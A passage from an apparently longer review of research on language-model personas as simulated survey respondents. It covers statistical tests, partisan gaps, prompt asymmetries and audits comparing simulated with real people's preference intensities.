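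Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrases as the source of random variation. The researcher pairs each paraphrase of message A with one of message B, averages the difference between them over all personas, and then averages over the pairs. The researcher then repeatedly swaps the labels A and B at random within each pair and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of these recalculated averages that are at least as large as the original. If the messages are equally good, swapping the labels should make no systematic difference, however strongly the personas' responses are correlated.

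To measure the error rates, Helm and Priebe created 100 shoppers, each with an age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families played the shoppers and answered whether they would buy what a customer had asked for, which was always sneakers, requested in 50 different ways. Helm and Priebe repeatedly compared one set of these requests with another, so any difference a test found was false. At the usual 5% level, with 50 personas, the sign test found a difference in 31% to 72% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. The permutation test found one in 2% to 8%. These figures exclude the smallest Qwen model, which always answered yes.

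With five pairs of paraphrases, the permutation test has only 32 patterns of swaps. Two of these always give a result as large as the real one, so an exact p-value can't fall below 6.25%. The test sometimes rejected at the 5% level with five pairs only because Helm and Priebe sampled the patterns at random. An exact test at that level needs at least six pairs, and preferably more. When Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model compared sneakers with boots, the test detected a difference 49% of the time with five paraphrases asked 20 times each, and every time with 20 paraphrases asked five times each. The direction of the difference depended on the model, since Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model preferred sneakers and Qwen's preferred boots.

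For preference intensity, the most useful result is an estimate that Helm and Priebe needed along the way. Their statistical model splits each persona's readiness to say yes into three parts:

> log-odds of yes = persona's usual level + effect of the paraphrase on everyone + effect of the paraphrase on this persona

The last part is a persona-by-format interaction, meaning that the effect of a paraphrase depends on the persona. In the nine models with usable data, this interaction made up between 52% and 91% of the variance due to paraphrasing, and effects shared by all personas made up the rest. For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, a typical persona-specific effect would raise the chance of saying yes from 50% to about 76%.

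Personas still differed by more than this. From the published estimates for the same model, the variance between personas is roughly 3.8 and the interaction variance roughly 1.4. The coefficient *G* measures how well an experiment distinguishes personas. Leaving out noise, *G* is about 0.7 with one paraphrase and 0.9 with five. For Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, whose personas nearly all say yes, *G* is only about 0.4 with one paraphrase and 0.8 with five.

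These figures are rough and cover only shoe purchases, and the paraphrases changed the customer's message rather than the persona description. The log-odds also rise when a persona answers more consistently, so part of the interaction may be a change in decisiveness. Even so, the figures suggest that using five or six wordings can distinguish simulated people much better than using one.

### How well partisan differences survive

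In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) used a specification curve analysis to test differences between political parties. This involves listing every defensible way to run a study and checking how the result varies across them. The researchers varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. Their design has 2,592 cells, and they report on 600 specifications with six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

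The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans was in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, question framing explained the most variance in answers (16.0%). The choice of model was second at 6.5%, so the persona dimension explained at most 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most variance.

A partisan difference that holds in 95% of specifications is good evidence about direction, at least for groups as far apart as these. It is much weaker evidence about intensity, because a gap of 0.1 points counts the same as a gap of 2. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated partisan gaps were also 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those between real partisans.

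A model can exaggerate the gap between parties without exaggerating the strength of individual preferences. Suppose that eight of ten real Democrats favour a policy by one point and two oppose it by one point, and that ten real Republicans are the mirror image. The averages are 0.6 and −0.6, so the gap is 1.2. If all ten simulated Democrats favour the policy by one point and all ten simulated Republicans oppose it by one point, the gap is 2.0, although each person's preference is still only one point strong. To find out whether simulated partisans have stronger preferences, a researcher would need to report the strength of each citizen's preference as well as the party average.

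### The party instructions in the citizen assembly

The persona prompt in the citizen assembly treats the two parties differently. Besides giving the model a census profile and a randomly chosen party, Mazeika and colleagues included an instruction that discourages the most extreme views for Democrats ("do not assume far left ideologies") but the mildest views for Republicans ("do not assume moderate ideologies").

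This asymmetry could change intensities without changing any votes. Suppose three Democrats favour a carbon tax by 1, 2 and 3 points, and three Republicans oppose it by the same amounts. The vote is tied at 3 to 3, and the point totals are tied at 6 to 6. If the instructions lower the strongest Democrat from 3 to 2 and raise the mildest Republican from 1 to 2, the vote is still tied, but the tax loses by 7 points to 5. A researcher who saw only these totals might conclude that Republicans care more about the tax, even though the instructions created the difference.

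The instructions could change votes too, because the mildest Republicans are probably the ones most likely to vote for the tax. The effect on votes matters more for the assembly that Mazeika and colleagues ran, because they collected votes rather than intensities.

The asymmetry may be justified. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* recounts an earlier study's finding that simulated partisans in a debate drift towards the model's own views. If Llama-3.3-70B leans left, its Republicans might come out too moderate, and the extra line would make them more realistic. But the partisan gaps that Crainic and colleagues found were already too large, which is a reason not to push Republicans further from the centre.

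Mazeika and colleagues did not measure the effect of the two lines, but research on a similar kind of instruction suggests that they could matter. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used short persona descriptions, each meant to produce one answer without leading the model to guess the person's other views. Including a warning against such guesses was important, but its exact wording was less so.

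The assembly assigns party independently of the profile, which would make a test easy. A researcher could present the Ohio electrician as a Democrat and as a Republican and ask about the carbon tax, using four versions of the prompt: the original lines, no lines, the lines swapped between the parties, and the same line for both. If the Republican electrician's preference is stronger than the Democrat's only with the original lines, the difference comes from those lines.

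### What exists on the strength of each persona

No study seems to have described the same simulated citizens in several equivalent ways and reported how strongly each one prefers a policy. In the nearest experiment, *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They described each persona in three ways that they considered equivalent: with words for frequency, with ratings on a seven-point scale, and in a paraphrase that reordered the information. Each model played each version 50 times and filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36.

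The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in scores and the form of the prompt explained 0.5%, so by this usual measure the results are very stable across prompt forms. But the difference between the average scores for the moderate and high personas was less stable.

| Form of the persona prompt | Moderate | High | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a seven-point scale | 15.1 | 30.1 | 15.0 |
| Words for frequency | 21.1 | 28.2 | 7.1 |
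| Paraphrase | 19.3 | 28.6 | 9.3 |

The high persona scored higher in every version. The gap was more than twice as large with ratings as with words. When three of the seven models rated all the personas' accounts of a working day, the gaps were 7.3 with ratings and 2.3 with words.

The prompt's 0.5% share of the variance doesn't show this because the analysis measures the prompt's effect as an average over personas. Asking for ratings instead of words lowered the moderate persona's score and raised the high persona's, so the changes partly cancel. The statistical model has no interaction term, so the remaining differences are part of the unexplained 6.8%. The persona's share is large partly because of the personas chosen, since the low one scored only about 1 point. Among citizens with more similar preferences, the same interaction would account for much more of the variance.

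The prompts may also not have been quite equivalent. A middle rating on a seven-point scale may describe milder symptoms than the corresponding word for frequency. Researchers who describe how much a citizen cares about an issue would have the same problem, because "fairly strongly" doesn't correspond to an exact number.

A correlation would hide a change like this if it stretched every gap. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, therefore also report Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when two sets of scores differ in their average or their spread:

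> concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance of *x* + variance of *y* + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²]

Zhang and colleagues compared personas' ratings of their own personality with the traits they showed in written answers. For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, the correlation averaged 0.71 and the concordance 0.59. The gap between the two measures was similar for personas based on conversations with chatbots. Concordance also depends on how close the scores are in value, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with scores of 2, 4 and 6 but have a concordance of only 0.36.

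The choice of measure can also affect which persona description looks best. Zhang and colleagues described some personas by a raw conversation and others by profiles that a model had extracted from it. For written answers on one of their datasets, the ranking of these descriptions by correlation was unrelated to their ranking by concordance. A researcher comparing how strongly citizens hold their preferences should report both measures, because concordance also falls when a format stretches everyone's answers equally, even though this stretching doesn't change a collective ranking.

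In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real people who had rated their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans from 1 to 10. He measured each person's preference gap by subtracting one rating from the other. He used 252 configurations, which varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. The rank correlation between simulated and real gaps ranged from −0.29 to 0.22, so the configurations did not all put the 85 people in the same order. However, Cummins did not compare the configurations with each other.

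His published data would allow that comparison. A researcher could keep only the configurations with full demographic detail, so that the facts about each person stay the same, and calculate how much of the variation in preference gaps comes from the person, the configuration and the interaction between them. With only one simulated answer per person in each configuration, the interaction would include noise, and separating it from that noise would require repeated answers. Testing the persona prompt itself would require presenting the same facts about each person in several forms, such as a list, a paragraph and an interview.

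## Comparisons with the people whom personas describe

A difference between two personas can stay the same across question wordings, response formats and persona descriptions and still misrepresent the people they describe. Suppose a model always rates the electrician's preference for the carbon tax at four points and the teacher's at two. This difference may come from a stereotype that electricians feel strongly about taxes. If real electricians care no more than real teachers do, the difference is wrong, and rewording can't reveal the error because it is the same in every version.

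Checking a persona's accuracy requires answers from real people. In a matched design, researchers build each persona from one survey respondent's record, hold back that person's answers to some questions, and compare those answers with the model's. Taday Morocho and colleagues used this design to count how often a model's answer matched the person's. Larger studies can also show whether simulated people differ from one another the way real people do.

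### One persona for each of 14,000 Europeans

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in a recent round of the European Social Survey. Each persona prompt listed 31 attributes that the respondent had reported: the country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the respondent resembled someone who cares for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each persona, one per prompt, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and obedience.

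The researchers measured how strongly the attributes determine the answers. They fitted the same kind of regression to the people's answers and to each model's, and tested it on respondents it had not seen. They then put the results on a common scale:

> variance explained by the persona = *R*² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of the people's answers)

*R*² is the share of the variance in the answers that the regression predicts. On whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, the persona attributes predict 78% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 23% of the variance in people's answers. Gemini's answers also have 1.57 times the variance of people's, so the variance that the attributes predict in Gemini's answers is 1.22 times the total variance among real respondents.

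Obedience is an extreme case. The table shows the averages over all 15 questions, where 1 is the total variance of the people's answers.

| | Explained by the attributes | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The attributes explain 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. In standard deviations, the spread between profiles is about 1.8 times as wide for Gemini as for people, and about 1.6 times as wide for GPT-5-mini.

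The models still predict individuals poorly. The correlation between a persona's answer and the matched person's answer averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. People with the same profile often disagree, so no method could predict very well from these attributes. But a regression using the same attributes reached 0.44. It was trained on thousands of other respondents' answers to the same questions, which the models did not have in their prompts. Even so, the gap suggests that the models often misjudge how people with a given profile would answer.

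GPT-5-mini answered every question three times as each of 1,000 personas, and stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in its answers. The correlation of 0.26 shows that this stability does not make the answers a reliable measurement of individuals. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the attributes leave unexplained, so asking the same persona again is a poor substitute for asking another person with the same profile.

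These figures come from one prompt layout, with the values listed just before the question. Another layout might give the values less influence.

### Too much difference between personas, too little overall

Researchers often report that simulated respondents vary too little. The table shows that this can be true even when personas differ too much from one another. GPT-5-mini's answers have only 61.5% of the total variance in human answers, because the model leaves out most of the disagreement among people with the same profile. But the variance that depends on the profile is more than twice as large as in the human answers.

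Correcting the answers by stretching them until their total variance matches people's would exaggerate the differences between profiles even more. Shrinking those differences would help only if they matched people's in everything but size, and often they don't. Suchecki and Florès also correlated each model's answers with the answers that the regression predicts for real people with the same profiles. These correlations averaged 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. Combined with the variances for each question, they imply that only about half of Gemini's persona-explained variance, and about two fifths of GPT-5-mini's, follows the differences predicted for people. The rest reflects differences between profiles that real people don't show, or at least that the regression doesn't detect.

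The size of the error also depends on the question. When the regression predicts a one-point difference between two people, Gemini's answers differ by an average of about two points on whether most people can be trusted, but by only 0.28 points on interest in politics. On the political interest question, Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people. A fifth of the people said they were not interested at all, an answer the models almost never gave.

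If Gemini's answers overstate differences on one issue and understate them on another, even the ratio between one citizen's intensities on the two issues may be wrong, so a single correction for each persona would not be enough.

### Withholding the most influential attributes

Both models rely heavily on attributes close in meaning to the question. In GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the persona's attitude to nature alone explains 0.40 units of human variance, compared with 0.05 in people's answers. The models make less use of attributes with no obvious link to the question. Country accounts for about a third of what the attributes can predict about people's answers, but only 9% of what they can predict about GPT-5-mini's.

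To test this dependence, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers on each question. For the question on climate responsibility, these were caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt itself changed the answers. The model answered all 15 questions as 1,000 personas under each condition.

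With the full profile, the persona explained 0.427 units of human variance. Deleting the lines reduced this to 0.230, and marking the values as not recorded reduced it to 0.219, a loss of about half in each case. GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining attributes, but this made up for only 14% to 19% of the loss. About 53% of answers changed after the deletion, compared with about 30% between identical runs.

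When the profiles contained fewer facts, the total variance of GPT-5-mini's answers fell from 61% of the human variance to about 43%. The share of answers matching the most common answer to each question rose from 45% to 55% on average, so the missing information made the simulated population look more united. A loss of predictable variation is reasonable, because a profile with fewer facts distinguishes people less well, but the total spread of opinion among real people doesn't depend on which facts a researcher writes down.

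How much simulated citizens differ therefore depends partly on which attributes the prompt lists. If a researcher adds that the electrician cares deeply about nature and the teacher doesn't, the gap between their simulated views on a carbon tax will probably widen more than it would between real people. Without those details, the gap may be too small. The profiles in Mazeika and colleagues' citizen assembly include a political party but no personal values, so the model may rely heavily on party when answering political questions.

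The effect of removing the three attributes varies between questions. On loyalty to the country's leaders, the variance explained by personas fell by about 90%. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, it rose by about 20–25%, because the model relied on other attributes, such as openness to new experiences. A researcher therefore can't use the length of a profile to predict how much the simulated citizens will differ from one another.

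### Repeatable answers in two workplace audits

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found a similar mismatch between stability and accuracy with much less information about each person. It used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. Thirty-seven models answered the questionnaire as 100 of these employees, using 11 profile fields such as age, education, position and sector.

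When 31 of the models answered 20 times as each of 30 employees, most were at least as consistent as people who take such a questionnaire twice. But for the median model, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated employee identified the real one about 99% of the time.

Simulated employees varied their answers less than real employees did, which bears directly on intensity. A single real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the questions, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. Answers like these will usually understate the gap between two of a citizen's ratings, and the audit did not test whether they understate it equally for everyone.

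The models reproduced the direction of a human effect better than its size. In the human data, employees with better attitudes to change are more engaged, and engaged employees rate their performance higher. Thirty-six of the 37 models reproduced the direction of this indirect effect, but the median model's effect was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in the human data. For 20 of the models, a regression trained on simulated employees to predict performance from attitudes and engagement did worse on real employees than predicting the average for everyone.

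The audit also shows that models do not always exaggerate differences between groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched only an employee's position between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations. The real difference between managers and other employees was 0.46. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference. Perhaps the models exaggerate less when the profile contains no personal values that resemble the question. The figures for position are also not fully comparable, because real managers differ from other employees in more than their position. If those other characteristics also affect the models' answers, the full difference between simulated managers and non-managers could be larger than 0.49.

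In their later audit of decision models, which return a probability for each answer, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how much these profiles help predict an individual's answers. They trained a regression on data from 163 other employees and used it to forecast the answers of the original 100. The regression was only 1.0% more accurate than a baseline that ignored the profiles and predicted the other employees' answer frequencies for everyone. All 14 decision models did worse than this baseline, by 6% to 55%.

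The decision models ranked people about as well as the regression did, but their forecasts differed more from person to person than the profiles seem to justify. The share of variance that depended on the respondent was 2 to 25 times as large as in the regression's forecasts. The regression's forecasts probably vary too little, since it learned from only 163 people, but the models' own accuracy also suggests that their forecasts varied too much. When the researchers mixed each model's forecasts with the general answer frequencies, the best mixture gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%.

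Newer models don't seem to resemble people more closely. The later audit included 11 text-generating models released after the first audit, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their median was 0.64 on a score that combines several kinds of similarity to the human data, compared with 0.70 for 36 older models, a difference that could be due to chance. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling error would explain in five of ten product lines, and higher by that much in none.

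When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used only the 100 employees as the benchmark, other samples of 100 real employees had an average combined score of 0.79, and eight of the generative models scored higher. The combined score therefore doesn't show that a high-scoring model has simulated these particular people well, or that a model with a slightly lower score has failed.

### Giving the model more information about each person

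*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* tested whether longer profiles improve predictions of attitudes to retirement, using a survey of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. Qwen 3 14B predicted each person's answer to a question from either seven demographic facts or about 175 of the person's other answers. The table shows the correlations between predicted and real answers, and includes a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained separately for each question.

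| Question | Demographic facts | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The extra answers helped on all three questions. They also brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one on 12 of 15 questions. Some of this improvement may come from answers to closely related questions, because the researchers removed only the target question from each person's record.

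When the model was given only demographic facts, its answers tended to fall in the middle of the scale. People's expectations of working full time after 63 cluster near the two ends, but the model placed most people in between. The study also divided the scale into thirds and found that the people whom the model placed in the lowest third had, on average, given higher answers than the people whose answers were actually in that third. This is less convincing evidence of a pull toward the middle, because any imperfect prediction would produce the same pattern by placing some people in the lowest third who don't belong there.

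Putting people in the middle especially distorts measurements of intensity, because it makes a bitterly divided group look indifferent if the model can't predict who is on which side. Averaging probabilities has the same effect.

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't always make its answers more like theirs. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, usually based on a long record of their answers. Suchecki and Florès report that Peng and colleagues tested twins built from more than 500 answers per person in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026), which covers 19 preregistered studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.20. Accuracy was 0.748 for twins with the full record and 0.746 for twins with only demographic facts.

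The kind of information a model is given about a person may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès also cite Park and colleagues (2024), whose simulations predicted survey answers better when based on two-hour interviews than when based on demographics. An interview may reveal which issues a person cares about, whereas a long list of answers gives the model more lines that happen to resemble the question.

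### What group averages can support

A researcher who wants to know what a public would choose may not need to predict each person's choice. Errors about individuals can cancel in a large sample, so simulated samples often match people's averages and rankings even when single personas are wrong. For example, the semantic similarity ratings of Maier and colleagues ranked products much as people did. Suchecki and Florès cite Wang (2026), another study of the same European survey, in which naming the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, although accuracy in predicting individuals remained negligible.

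The models' answers are also often sensible guesses about a typical person. After Suchecki and Florès removed each model's average error on each question, Gemini's answer was closer to the predicted answer for a profile than the real person's answer was in 57% of cases, and GPT-5-mini's was closer in 62%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the predicted answer is an average and real people usually differ from the average. But for life satisfaction, the models' answers correlated with the predicted answers at 0.82 and 0.84, so on some questions the models clearly capture how groups differ.

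Before that correction, the models' average answers differed from people's by about half a human standard deviation on the typical question, and not always in the same direction. On whether immigrants make the country a better place to live, Gemini's average was 0.27 standard deviations less favourable than people's, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.73 more favourable. A larger sample would not remove this disagreement between the two models.

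Human answers are also a noisy benchmark. People misread questions, answer carelessly and change their minds, so even a perfect simulation of someone's settled views would sometimes disagree with the survey record. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much noise would explain their main result. On the typical question, noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers before people's attributes determined their views as strongly as they determine GPT-5-mini's answers. That much noise seems implausible for most of these questions. Even if half of the variance in people's answers were noise, the correlations for individual predictions would rise only from 0.28 and 0.26 to about 0.39 and 0.37.

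### Accurate answers and accurate intensities

Most of these studies score how well a model reproduces a person's answer, not how strongly the person prefers one option. A model can do well on the first and still get the second wrong. Suppose four people rate their support for a carbon tax at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model gives them −1, −2, 2 and 1. The correlation is 0.8, which would be an excellent result in this field, and the model puts everyone on the correct side. But it gives mild ratings to the two people with strong views and strong ratings to the two with mild views.

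A model can match a group's average preference and still misreport how strongly individual members feel. Suppose that 55 of 100 electricians favour a tax by three points and 45 oppose it by three, a net total of 30 points in favour. If the model gives every electrician the group's average, all 100 favour the tax by 0.3 points. The total is right, but each preference is a tenth of its actual strength. If the model gives every electrician the most common answer, all 100 favour the tax by three points. Each intensity is right, but the total is 300 and the 45 opponents are reported as supporters.

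Whether a simulation is accurate enough depends on how the researcher will use the intensities. Adding up the first model's intensities would give the correct collective decision, at least on this issue. But the same intensities would be useless for finding an intense minority, or for the selection procedure of Kraiczy and colleagues, in which each person's approval depends on their own reward.

Cummins's comparison of simulated and real preference gaps comes closest to a direct test, and it found at best a weak correlation. Those gaps combine direction with strength. To isolate strength, a researcher could reuse the public answers that Suchecki and Florès collected. On questions with two opposing sides, such as whether the government should reduce differences in income, the researcher would measure how far each person's answer and the matching persona's answer are from the midpoint, and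 correlate the two distances. Comparing average distances by group would show whether a model overstates how strongly some groups feel. Both models played the same 14,000 people, so the researcher could also check whether the models agree on who cares most.

A model that reproduced every person's ratings perfectly would also reproduce the differences in scale use that Benjamin and colleagues found. A researcher comparing the strength of preferences between people would therefore have to correct the simulated ratings as carefully as the human ones.
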